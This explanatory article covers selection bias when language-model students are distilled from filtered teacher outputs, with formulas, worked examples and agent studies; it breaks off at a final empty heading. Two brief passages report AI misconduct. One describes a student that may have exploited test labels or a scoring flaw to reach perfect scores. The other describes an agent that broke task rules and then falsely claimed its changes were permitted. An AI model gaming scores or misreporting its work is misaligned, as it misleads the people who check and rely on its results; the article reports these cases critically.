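# Selection bias in distillation from filtered teacher outputs

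## How filtered distillation works and what the filter does to the data

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and developers use the method to get much of the teacher's ability at a lower running cost. When both are language models, the outputs are texts such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs, and answers to exam questions. Many developers discard the texts that fail some check and train the student on the rest. Because a teacher fails more often on hard problems than on easy ones, the check removes more of the hard material, and the student learns from an easier mix of problems than the developers started with.

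Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained a small image classifier to reproduce the probabilities that a large one gave to every possible label, including the tiny probabilities of wrong labels. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the small network made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 with the large network's probabilities as targets, compared with 67 for the large network. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they raised a single bias term by an amount picked on the test set itself. So a student can learn to recognise a class that is missing from its training data, at least when the teacher's probabilities include that class.

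Distillation between language models often passes on much less information. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) introduced training on finished text for machine translation, where the student learned from the highest-scoring translation found in a search through the teacher's candidates. Much work on reasoning models now also trains on finished text, partly because developers often have access only to the teacher's text output. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) includes this assumption in its definitions.

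Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, describe the standard recipe. The teacher writes several traces for each problem, a trace being the whole text of one attempt, reasoning and final answer together. The attempts differ because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) by a weighted random draw. A filter checks the traces, and those that pass form the kept set. The developers then fine-tune the student, which means that they continue the training of an existing model on new data. For each kept trace y on a problem x, they adjust the student to reduce

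−Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}),

where P is the student's probability and the sum runs over the tokens of the trace. In plain words, the student gets better at predicting each next token from the problem and the text so far. Discarded traces do not appear in this sum, and a problem whose traces all failed contributes nothing to it.

The number of attempts per problem varies. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), a public effort to rebuild the training pipeline of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, mostly drew two, while Zhang and colleagues drew 30 for their baseline. In some pipelines the teacher and the student are the same model, which trains on its own successful attempts. Researchers call this self-improvement or self-distillation, and the arithmetic below also applies to it.

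### Three filters and the information each one needs

A correctness filter keeps a trace when its final answer matches a reference answer or when its program passes a test, so it needs a usable answer key. Hugging Face sampled a teacher model's answers to 400,000 mathematics problems and found at least one correct answer for 55% of them. Some of the remaining problems had an empty reference answer, or one in a format that the checking software could not read. The engineers recovered 28,000 problems by having a language model judge a subset of the rejected ones, which showed that the checker had rejected some correct answers.

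A confidence filter keeps an output when the model's own probability for it exceeds a threshold. It needs no answer key, but it does need those probabilities, which a developer who receives only text may not have. The idea comes from self-training of classifiers, where a model labels unlabelled examples and then trains on these pseudo-labels as if they were true. Confidence filtering relies on a link between uncertainty and error. *Gated Relational Alignment via Confidence-based Distillation for Efficient VLMs* (2026) measured that link for a model that answers science questions about images, using entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs) to measure uncertainty. Across single examples, the correlation between entropy and error was 0.484. When the researchers sorted the examples into ten groups by entropy, a straight line fitted the groups' error rates with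 an R² of 0.901. But a filter acts on single examples, where entropy accounts for under a quarter of the variation in error, so any threshold will pass some wrong outputs and reject some right ones. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) instead uses a relative test, which suppresses the training update on a sequence when the teacher is less reliable there than the student.

A consensus filter needs several attempts at each problem and a way to tell when two answers are the same, but no answer key or probabilities. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, sampled 32 traces per question from a 540-billion-parameter model, took the most common final answer, and kept every trace that reached it. One of their examples asks for the cost of a restaurant meal with a $10 appetizer, four $20 main courses and a 20% tip. Two of three traces arrive at $108. The other leaves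 out the appetizer and arrives at $96, so the filter drops it without checking either answer against a key.

On grade-school mathematics, Huang and colleagues found that answers with a larger share of the votes were more often correct. Other versions of the filter also require a minimum share. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), one baseline keeps a problem only when the leading answer gets at least half the votes, and 56 of 83 competition problems met that requirement. Another consensus method in the paper used the same minimum on the same problems. Its samples agreed unanimously on 44 problems, the leading answer got less than half the votes on 27, and the other 12 fell in between. Most of the problems that pass at this threshold are therefore ones on which the model gave the same answer every time.

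### The selection formula

Let p(x) be the frequency of problem x in the starting set, T(y | x) the probability that the teacher writes output y on it, and a(x, y) the probability that the filter accepts that output (for most filters, simply 0 or 1). A kept pair of problem and output then has a frequency proportional to p(x) T(y | x) a(x, y). Adding up over all possible outputs gives the share of outputs that the filter accepts on problem x:

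A(x) = Σ T(y | x) a(x, y).

The frequency of the problem in the kept set is therefore

q(x) = p(x) A(x) / Z,

where Z is the filter's acceptance rate over the whole starting set. The filter leaves the mix of problems alone only if it accepts the same share of outputs on every problem. Otherwise each problem gains or loses weight in proportion to A(x).

For a perfect correctness filter, A(x) is the pass rate c(x), the share of the teacher's outputs on that problem that are correct. Two equally common problems with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.05 therefore enter the kept set at odds of 18 to 1. For a confidence filter, A(x) is the share of outputs above the threshold. For a consensus filter, A(x) is the leading answer's share of the votes if that share reaches the minimum and zero otherwise, whether or not the answer is correct. Confidence and consensus filters thus favour problems on which the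 teacher is sure or consistent. These are mostly easy problems, but they also include problems on which the teacher repeatedly gives the same wrong answer (correlated errors).

Coverage is a separate quantity: the share of problems with at least one output in the kept set. If the teacher makes k independent attempts at a problem with pass rate c, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − c)^k.

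Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, use the same expression to measure which problems a model can solve. In their toy example, a question with a pass rate of 0.003 still has a 54% chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts. They also calculate that after 256 failures in a row, the pass rate is below about 1.2% at 95% confidence, but not necessarily zero. Zhang and colleagues sampled their teacher 64 times on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and got no correct trace for about 13% of the hard problems. By the same calculation, the pass rate on a problem with 64 failures could still be as high as roughly 4.6%. The teacher may therefore be able to solve a problem missing from the kept set if it is given more attempts.

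### A worked example

Suppose the starting set holds 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard problems, with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05. The teacher attempts each problem four times, and a perfect correctness filter checks every attempt.

| Problems | Pass rate | Expected kept outputs (of 400) | Share of kept set | Problems with any kept output | Share if each problem keeps only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
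| Easy | 0.9 | 360 | 62% | 100 | 47% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 200 | 34% | 94 | 44% |
| Hard | 0.05 | 20 | 3% | 19 | 9% |

Hard problems make up a third of the original set but only 3% of the kept outputs. About 81 of the 100 hard problems have no kept outputs, and the other 19 have just over one each, while easy problems average 3.6.

Extra sampling changes the mix only if developers also limit how many traces each problem may contribute. Without a limit, 64 attempts per problem raise coverage of the hard problems from 19% to 96%, but the trace counts for all three difficulty levels grow sixteenfold, so the hard share stays at 3%. With 64 attempts and one kept trace per problem, hard problems make up about 32% of the data, close to their original third. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (Xu, Peng et al., 2025) uses a dataset of this kind, in which the teacher tries each problem until it produces a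 correct trace. The expected number of attempts is 1/c, which in this example is about 20 for a hard problem and 1.1 for an easy one.

Other design choices make the filter harsher. *Imprinting* (2026) compares students of different teachers and, to give them identical question sets, keeps a question only if all four teacher variants answer it correctly at least once. On one of its two sources, each variant has four attempts. If the variants had the pass rates of the example and failed independently, this rule would keep 77% of the medium problems and about one in a thousand of the hard ones. A cap on length can also work as a filter. Hugging Face allowed 16,000 tokens per trace, and its engineers found that only 75% of problems could be solved in under 8,000 and that most of the rest needed all 16,000. A trace that hits the cap has no final answer to check, so the cap lowers the measured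 pass rate on problems that need long solutions.

Length also has the opposite effect. The training loss adds up over tokens, so a long trace carries more weight than a short one. If hard traces were four times as long as the others, hard problems would supply 12.5% of the training tokens in the example instead of 3%.

The three pass rates are invented, but real ones spread about as widely. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, sampled a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on a large problem set. It almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost never solved about 18%. Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025), in *Aryabhata*, report the full count for a model they built for the Indian engineering entrance exam. They drew four attempts at each of about 130,000 questions:

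| Correct attempts out of four | Questions | Correct traces | Share of correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31,470 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 9,647 | 9,647 | 3% |
| 2 | 9,066 | 18,132 | 5% |
| 3 | 12,643 | 37,929 | 11% |
| 4 | 67,247 | 268,988 | 80% |

The filter removed every trace for just under a quarter of the questions. The model always solved about half of the questions, and these supplied four fifths of the correct traces. Rastogi and colleagues trained on only a tenth of this always-solved group, which cut its share to about 29%. They saved the never-solved questions for a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and gets a reward for right answers. Developers who train on every correct trace get the full skew toward easy questions. Published data also shows this effect. *DART-Math* (2024) reports that MetaMathQA, a synthetic mathematics dataset, lost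 over half of the hardest problems in its source.

When a model trains on its own filtered outputs over several rounds, the skew toward easy problems can grow with each round. If a round of mostly easy data lowers the pass rate on hard problems, or raises it less than the pass rate on easier ones, the next round keeps an even smaller share of hard solutions. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) studies this gradual loss of hard or rare cases, which researchers call tail narrowing. The self-generated data in the study contained fewer problems from the hardest levels than the original set did, and its solutions were shorter.

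### Which solutions to a problem remain

So far the question has been which problems stay in the data. The filter also selects among the solutions to a single problem, and the formula splits the two effects exactly. The frequency of a kept pair is q(x) times q(y | x), where

q(y | x) = T(y | x) a(x, y) / A(x)

is the teacher's distribution over outputs restricted to those that pass. A developer can rebalance the problems, and so repair q(x), without touching q(y | x). On an easy problem the restriction changes little, since nine traces in ten pass anyway. On a hard problem it keeps one trace in twenty, and that trace may be unusually careful or merely lucky.

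Traces that pass the filter can also be near copies of one another. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew 100 solutions per grade-school problem from a 7-billion-parameter model. On average 53 were correct, but these contained only about five distinct sets of equations. A 33-billion-parameter model averaged 89 correct solutions but fewer than three distinct ones. Students trained on one trace per distinct set of equations did about as well as students trained on all the copies. If the 3.6 traces on an easy problem in the worked example are nearly the same text, they add less than their number suggests, though they still take up their share of the training. The example is therefore a slightly weaker guide to what the student learns.

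A trace that passes the filter can also contain irrelevant text. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) points out that a checker for programming tasks extracts and runs only the block of code, so a correct program followed by unrelated writing passes, and the student trains on the entire text. In one of the paper's mathematics examples, a trace correctly answers a question about a painted wall with the fraction 1/5, then goes on to discuss spelling.

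Several methods therefore choose among the correct traces. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) favours correct traces to which the student assigns high probability, arguing that a student cannot use a step if it could never have produced the steps before it. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* ranks traces by likelihood, but warns that this sometimes favours repetitive text. Hugging Face scored correct answers with a separate model trained to grade mathematics and kept the best, but this did no better than picking a correct answer at random. The grader was given only the final answers without the reasoning, so a grader given the whole trace might still help.

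### Suspected harms, and three responses

The most direct worry is that filtering favors easy problems, so the student may stay weak on hard ones. Early evidence conflicts, even within on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the traces and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. *Pair-In, Pair-Out* (2026) kept a question only if the teacher solved it in a minimum share of four attempts, and raised that minimum step by step. The student's average accuracy rose throughout, but its chance of at least one correct answer in four tries peaked at a minimum of 50% and then fell, which the paper attributes to the loss of the hardest questions. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that mathematics problems the teacher failed on all four attempts were as useful for training as problems it solved every time. That finding does not carry over directly to training on filtered text,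 because an on-policy teacher can supply probabilities for a problem it cannot solve, whereas a filter would leave no text for that problem.

Filtering may also make the student poorly calibrated, so that it is more confident than its accuracy justifies. In the worked example, the teacher gets 95% of its attempts at hard problems wrong, and the filter removes all of those attempts. Every trace the student sees on a hard problem therefore ends in a correct answer. Nothing in the kept data distinguishes a problem the teacher nearly always solves from one it solved once in twenty tries, so the student may write with the same confidence on both.

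The student may also inherit the teacher's errors, mostly on the problems where the teacher is weakest. If the checker in the example accepts 2% of wrong outputs, it admits fewer than one bad trace in 360 on the easy problems. On the hard problems, it admits seven or eight of the 380 wrong outputs alongside the 20 correct ones, so more than a quarter of the hard data is wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether to discard wrong outputs. Supporters of strict filtering keep only outputs judged correct, because a wrong trace trains the student to reproduce wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues and Ding and colleagues filter, then restore the hard problems by using hints to help a model reach correct solutions it did not find alone. Deng and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also train on wrong outputs, using them as examples of mistakes. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports that students trained on all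 of the teacher's outputs outperformed students trained only on its correct answers.

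## The case for keeping only outputs judged correct

Supporters of strict filtering point out that the training loss has no term for whether a trace is correct. The student is trained to reproduce wrong steps in the kept set just as it is trained to reproduce correct ones, so they argue that developers should show it only work they want repeated.

Bad examples can even leave a model worse than it was before training. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on about 35,800 recorded attempts by various other agents, models that solve computing tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of terminal tasks, fell from 47.0% to 36.7%. They then had one stronger teacher solve the same kind of tasks from scratch, and the student trained on those solutions scored 52.1%. The results support the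 premise that poor demonstrations do damage, but they don't show whether filtering helps, because neither training set was filtered for correctness.

Checking also takes little effort where an answer key or a test already exists. A program can compare a final answer with a key instantly, while an expert might need an hour to write the solution. Checking takes more work when developers must build the tests themselves. For *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 5,723 terminal tasks, each with its own starting files and tests. Building these environments cost $477, slightly more than the $421 for the teacher's attempts, but the whole dataset still cost 17 cents per trace.

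The method has also had some success in practice. Wu and colleagues trained their final model on about 32,000 verified traces, and its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score rose from 46.2% to 58.1%, compared with 74.5% for the teacher. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, describe accept-or-reject filtering as a basic component of modern training pipelines and give DeepSeek-Coder, an open model for programming, as an example.

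### How a verifier prevents model collapse

A model trained on generated data copies the errors in that data and adds its own. If the next model trains on its output, the errors can accumulate until performance drops, which researchers call model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* that generated data contains plenty of good material, but a way to select it is missing.

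Feng and colleagues first showed this on a task with computable answers. They trained a small language model to predict the five eigenvalues of a 5×5 matrix. When the model chose the most likely token at each step, 20.2% of its answers were within 1% of the truth. When it kept 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was right for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate it ranked as most probable was right for only 19.2%. An outside check could therefore triple the share of matrices answered correctly, while filtering by the model's own confidence would have gained nothing.

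Their theorem gives the conditions under which an imperfect verifier is good enough. Suppose that each example has one of two labels and that the teacher's label is wrong with probability p. The verifier accepts a share φ of the right labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. The kept set then contains right and wrong labels in the ratio

(1 − p)φ : pψ.

The student is a simple linear classifier with unlimited data. It learns the correct rule if the right labels outnumber the wrong ones, which happens when

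p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Above that threshold, the student learns the opposite of the correct rule. With no filter, ψ and φ are both 1 and the threshold is one half. A verifier that accepts every right label and one wrong label in five raises the threshold to 0.83, so a teacher that is wrong four times in five can still produce a perfect student. Only the ratio of ψ to φ matters. In this idealised setting, a verifier that rejects half the good outputs does no harm, because there are always more.

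The theorem uses acceptance rates averaged over all examples, so a verifier can meet its condition on the dataset as a whole and fail it on the hard problems. If the teacher's pass rate is 0.9, the condition holds even for a verifier that is somewhat more likely to accept a wrong output than a right one. At a pass rate of 0.05, the verifier must be more than 19 times as likely to accept a right output as a wrong one. Open-ended answers relax this requirement because wrong answers usually differ from one another while right ones agree, but this does not help where the teacher keeps making the same mistake.

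Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on the eigenvalue task and on news summaries written by the language model Llama-2. Students trained on unselected outputs did worse than the model that generated the outputs, even with more data, while students trained on selected outputs could do better than that model, even when the selection was noisy. Selecting Llama-2's summaries with the newer Llama-3 gave worse students than selecting them with Llama-2 itself, so the strongest available model is not always the best filter for a given teacher.

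### What repeated filtering converges on

Yi and colleagues ask what happens when the cycle of generating, filtering and retraining runs many times with a verifier that is slightly wrong. They use linear regression, where the goal is to learn an unknown list of coefficients θ* from noisy data. The verifier has its own approximate version of the coefficients, θ_c, and a tolerance r. It accepts a data point with input x and output y if

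|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where σ_c allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*. In each round the current model generates data, the verifier removes the points that fail the test, and the next model fits what remains.

Suppose models are trained to estimate a single number whose true value is 0.2, and a verifier centred on 0 accepts anything between −1 and 1. The first model's estimate is 0.5, and the values it generates scatter around that with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier rejects the 31% of values above 1 but only the 7% below −1, so the remaining values average about 0.14, which becomes the next model's estimate. Further rounds give 0.04 and then 0.01. The error falls from 0.30 to 0.06 after one round, then rises to 0.16 and 0.19. The estimate settles at 0, where the verifier rejects equally from both sides. The final error is 0.2, the distance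 between the verifier's centre and the true value.

Yi and colleagues prove the general result that retraining converges on the verifier's centre in the long run. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the end point. They also describe a trade-off between variance and bias within a single round. A model trained on little real data has a noisy estimate, and filtering reduces the noise by bringing in outside information but also pulls the estimate toward the verifier's errors. Early rounds can therefore improve the model even with a flawed verifier, and later rounds can undo some of that improvement.

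Experiments fit both parts of this account. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. The digits became sharp and looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 images, while retraining without the filter led to severe degradation. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports the later decline in mathematical reasoning, where performance rose and then fell with a reward model as the filter and a fixed amount of generated data per round. When the amount of data grew each round, the curves were smoother and mostly rose, though some fell under very long training.

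Most distillation runs for a single round with a separate teacher, so the first-round gain is more relevant than the long-run result, which applies mainly to repeated self-improvement. How much the long-run result matters there depends on the verifier. A correct answer key is unbiased about final answers, but a checker may still favour certain formats, and a model used as a judge may favour a certain style. Yi and colleagues also cite theoretical work on selection by reward, in which the model converges on the highest-reward outputs and loses diversity.

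### Evidence from agents

Agents are a good test of correctness filtering because a program can often check their work. Wu and colleagues had an agent write a test suite for each task and counted an attempt as successful only if every test passed. They then compared students trained on all the teacher's traces with students trained only on those that passed. They did this for tasks within one code project and for harder tasks in which the agent had to carry a feature from one project to another.

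| Tasks | Traces used | Number of traces | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | All | 35,100 | 56.0 ± 3.3 |
| One project | Passed only | 25,400 | 56.4 ± 2.6 |
| Two projects | All | 7,100 | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Two projects | Passed only | 3,500 | 55.4 ± 2.7 |

All four datasets raised the student's score well above its untuned 46.2. Filtering made almost no difference on the simpler tasks and added 2.2 points on the harder ones, but the reported uncertainties of 2 to 3 points are as large as these differences. If they are standard deviations over the six runs behind each score, the 2.2-point gain is about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence at best. It is safer to conclude that the filter did no visible harm while removing 28% of the traces on simpler tasks and half of those on harder ones. Removing them saves training time, though the teacher still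 has to generate them.

Filtering shifted the mix toward easier tasks. The teacher passed the tests on 72.3% of the one-project tasks and 49.2% of the two-project tasks, so the share of two-project tasks in the combined pool fell from 17% to 12%.

The gap is larger in Tang, Shen and colleagues' *BrowserForge* (2026), which trains agents to use websites from screenshots alone. The pipeline has no tests. A rule first removes runs that do not end with a proper finishing action, and a large vision-language model then judges from the task and the last three screenshots whether the agent succeeded. These two filters remove about 70% of the recorded steps. Another model rewrites the reasoning in the remaining steps into a uniform style. Tang and colleagues trained a student with 4 billion parameters on several versions of the data and measured its success on 300 tasks on live websites.

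| Training data | Success rate | Tasks solved (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned student) | 25.7% | 77 |
| Raw traces | 24.0% | 72 |
| Rule only | 27.0% | 81 |
| Judge only | 29.0% | 87 |
| Rule and judge | 31.0% | 93 |
| Rule, judge and rewriting | 33.3% | 100 |

Training on raw traces left the student slightly worse than no training. Cleaning the traces added 9.3 points over the raw data, with 7.0 from the two filters and 2.3 from rewriting. That split depends on the order of the steps, since Tang and colleagues did not try rewriting unfiltered traces. With 300 tasks, a score near 30% typically varies by about 2.6 points by chance, so the benefit of both filters together is more credible than the benefit of any single step. Filtering also depends on the accuracy of the judge, which has no access to most of what the agent did.

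In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) use GPT-5 as the teacher, giving it up to 256 attempts at each machine-learning research task, such as improving an image classifier. An attempt succeeds if it beats a given baseline. They compared students trained on unfiltered traces, on traces that scored well relative to other attempts at the same task, and on traces that beat the baseline, and report that the last group did best.

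The task-by-task results are less clear. Training on successes beat training without a filter on 9 of 13 benchmark tasks, but several of the wins were tiny, such as 0.9274 against 0.9246 in predicting house prices. The four losses were all on games or control problems. Three wins were large, but in two of them the student scored a perfect 100%, on the standard image sets CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Both sets contain ambiguous or mislabelled images, so a legitimate classifier should not reach that score. The student may have found the test labels or exploited a flaw in the scoring. If the teacher's traces contain tricks of this kind, a filter that selects for high scores will keep them. The comparison also has no error bars, and in the paper's other experiments the same student could solve CIFAR-10 in one run and produce nothing valid in the next.

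GPT-5 never beat the baseline on 195 of the 555 tasks, so a filter that keeps only successes also removes 35% of the tasks entirely, no matter how many attempts the remaining tasks contribute.

A broader filter gave similarly mixed results. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers scored their fine-tuning data for quality, including logical soundness and factual consistency. Removing about half the data raised the average over six benchmarks from 67.78 to 68.83. One reasoning benchmark rose by 10.10 points, so the other five fell by about 0.8 points on average.

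### When the test rejects good work

Cheng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about failed traces. Their teacher attempted each of 5,723 terminal tasks once and passed the tests on about 40%. They kept the failed traces in the training data, then measured the effect of removing them. They evaluated on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, so each score corresponds to a small number of solved tasks.

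| Training data | Traces | Student with 8 billion parameters | Student with 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traces | 5,700 | 15.7% (14 tasks) | 21.3% (19 tasks) |
| Reduced set, not limited to successes | 2,300 | 12.4% (11 tasks) | 18.0% (16 tasks) |
| Successes only | 2,300 | 10.1% (9 tasks) | 15.7% (14 tasks) |
| All traces, with failures suppressed | 5,700 | 9.0% (8 tasks) | 14.6% (13 tasks) |

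The untuned students scored 2.2% and 4.5%, so training on successes alone still helped considerably. But it helped less than training on everything, and the reduced set shows that having less data explains only part of the gap. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the failures cover harder tasks and contain useful examples of an agent correcting its mistakes. Each task had only one attempt, so removing the failures also removes 60% of the tasks.

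Suppressing the failures means reversing the training signal on them to make the student less likely to write each of their tokens. This method did worst of all. Cheng and colleagues argue that most steps in a failed trace are sound, and that the reversed signal penalizes them along with the few wrong ones.

Each student solved two fewer tasks when trained on successes instead of the reduced set, and one fewer still when training suppressed the failures instead of dropping them. Chance could produce gaps this small. The five-task gap between training on all traces and on successes alone is better evidence, and it appears at both model sizes, though it combines the effects of filtering and of having less data.

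Cheng and colleagues took 300 traces that had failed their tests and used four language models to check whether the agent had completed the task. The models each classified between 63% and 70% of the traces as completed, and a majority vote gave 67.7%. If that is right, the tests rejected about as many good traces as they accepted. The experiment would then provide little evidence about training on wrong outputs, because most of the "failures" would be correct work that was mislabeled.

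The theorem of Feng and colleagues helps explain why rejecting good outputs matters more in practice than in theory. A verifier that rejects half of the good outputs does no harm to a student with unlimited data, but a developer with 5,700 traces loses about 2,300 usable examples. The loss may also be greater on complex tasks, where a sound solution has more chances to miss a detail the test requires, such as an exact file name.

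The 67.7% is open to doubt because the four judges read the agent's account of its work but did not run anything. Cheng and colleagues report that a common fault of their trained agent is to declare a task finished after breaking one of the task's rules. In one case it removed formatting warnings from a document by swapping in words that the task did not allow, then stated that the swaps were permitted. A judge that reads such a trace may believe it. The judges agreed well, but language models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not show that they were right.

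The way the tests were made partly supports the judges. Cheng and colleagues required every test to run without errors and to fail before the agent had done any work, and the second requirement catches tests that are too lenient. The procedure has no check for tests that are too strict, which would require a known correct solution to run them on. Hugging Face's checker for mathematics answers had the same fault.

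This may also be why the two terminal studies disagree. Wu and colleagues' teacher passed more often, and they still had 25,400 traces after filtering the simpler tasks, so they could lose good traces and still have enough. Cheng and colleagues were left with 2,300. Wu and colleagues do not measure how often their tests reject good work, so the comparison does not show whether better tests or more data made the difference.

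A filter can also check the outcome without removing every mistake. In longer sessions, in which a simulated user makes successive requests, Wu and colleagues kept failed rounds if the agent later recovered. About 70% of the 3,079 sessions they kept contain a failure that the agent later repaired. When they generated the sessions without tests after each round, the student's score on a benchmark of long sessions fell from 21.0 to 18.8. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, trained on runs that had ended in apparent success. In a sample of 100 runs by their student, 71 got stuck repeating actions, such as clicking the same spot four or more times with no effect. They attribute this to the agent's failure to detect that its actions have no effect. Examples of an agent detecting this and changing course might teach that skill, and a filter that removes unsuccessful runs may remove some of them.

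## The case for filtering and then restoring the hard problems

Many researchers agree that a student should train on correct solutions and object only to how the filter changes the mix of problems. They keep the filter and restore the hard problems, either by giving them a larger share of the sampling and training or by helping the teacher solve them. Helping the teacher has a drawback, because a teacher that is given the answer writes a different kind of solution.

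### The MetaMathQA audit

*DART-Math* examines the part of MetaMathQA made by sampling ChatGPT on the MATH training set, which has 7,500 competition problems that people rated from Level 1 to Level 5. ChatGPT made the same number of attempts at each problem, and a filter kept only the correct ones. Level 5 is the largest group in MATH, but 51.1% of its problems got no new solution, and the other Level 5 problems supplied only 10.5% of the samples.

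The team then ran the same procedure with its own teacher, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and compared the coverage with that of its new sampling rules.

| Dataset | All levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA | 82.8% | 98.1% | 93.6% | 86.7% | 76.6% | 48.9% |
| Same procedure, new teacher | 84.9% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 89.8% | 62.9% |
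| New sampling rules | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.1% |

A better teacher closed part of the gap at Level 5, but more than a third of those problems were still missing. *DART-Math* traces the skew to fixing the number of attempts per problem and leaving the number of correct answers to chance, which most developers do without noticing. The remedy is to fix the number of correct answers instead and let the number of attempts vary.

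Restoring the hard problems only works if the teacher can solve them at all. On 500 MATH problems, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL found at least one correct answer for 90% with about 100 attempts each, and for more than 99% with enough attempts. Most of the problems it hadn't solved after about 100 attempts therefore had a low but nonzero pass rate.

### Two sampling rules and their results

Under the Uniform rule, the teacher attempts each problem until it has 40 correct answers. Under Prop2Diff ("proportional to difficulty"), the target is proportional to the fail rate, the share of attempts that are wrong. The target is 192 correct answers for the hardest problems, 96 for a problem with half their fail rate, and at least one for every problem. Both rules cap the number of attempts, because the teacher would otherwise never finish some problems, and keep the correct answers it has produced by then.

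Ordinary sampling keeps traces in proportion to a problem's pass rate c. Uniform keeps the same number for every problem, and Prop2Diff keeps a number proportional to 1 − c. In the earlier worked example, hard problems would make up 3% of the data under ordinary sampling, a third under Uniform, and 61% under Prop2Diff. The real Prop2Diff dataset has an average of 14 correct answers per Level 1 problem and 107 per Level 5 problem.

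The team trained four students on each kind of data, always with about 590,000 examples and the same teacher. The table gives accuracy on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Student | MATH, ordinary | MATH, Uniform | MATH, Prop2Diff | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, Uniform | GSM8K, Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.7% | 43.5% | 45.5% | 82.3% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
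| Llama3-8B | 39.7% | 45.3% | 46.6% | 81.7% | 82.5% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0% | 52.9% | 53.6% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| Llama3-70B | 53.1% | 54.9% | 56.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 89.6% |

The two small general-purpose students gained 5 to 7 points on MATH. They also gained on harder tests from outside the training set, such as OlympiadBench, where Prop2Diff raised Mistral-7B from 8.7% to 14.7%. Prop2Diff lowered GSM8K accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 points, while Uniform showed no such loss. A loss of that size could be chance in any one student, but all four show it, and one would expect it from a rule that takes examples away from easy problems.

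The team drew about 150 million attempts, some 250 for every example in the final dataset, which took around 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. About 5 million attempts would have brought over 90% of problems to their Uniform target, so most of the computing went on the last few problems. The team suspects that a student would do nearly as well with only 85% or 90% of problems at their target. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes giving every problem 2 attempts, those still unsolved 10 more, and those that remain another 100. In the worked example, this would take about 7,200 attempts, compared with 33,600 for giving all 300 problems the full 112, and would still solve nearly every hard problem.

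### Why strong students gained little

DeepSeekMath-7B hardly improved on MATH under either rule. *DART-Math* suggests that the model's extensive pretraining on mathematics had already taught it most of what it could learn from the MATH and GSM8K training problems. If so, it would need new problems more than additional solutions to old ones. The scaling results fit this explanation. DeepSeekMath-7B passed 50% on MATH after a few thousand training examples, and going up to a million added only about 3 points, while Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gained more than 20.

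The teacher may also have limited the students' gains. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL scores 53.1% on MATH, and both strong students had already reached that level with ordinary sampling. A student that already matches its teacher has less to learn from the teacher's solutions, however they are balanced. Llama3-70B still reached 56.1% with Prop2Diff, so the teacher's score was not a strict upper limit.

The gain persisted on some tests. With Prop2Diff, DeepSeekMath-7B's score rose from 27.2% to 32.2% on TheoremQA, which tests applying theorems, and from 19.1% to 21.7% on OlympiadBench, but fell from 41.9% to 40.7% on college problems. The model's average over six tests rose by 1.1 points. The team trained each student once per dataset, so a difference that small may be noise.

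Another experiment tested whether coverage alone explains the gains. The team added one correct trace for each hard problem that ordinary sampling had missed, and accuracy on MATH barely changed. Because the dataset had dozens of traces per problem, these additions fixed the coverage but left the mix of problems almost as skewed as before.

### Weighting the kept traces instead

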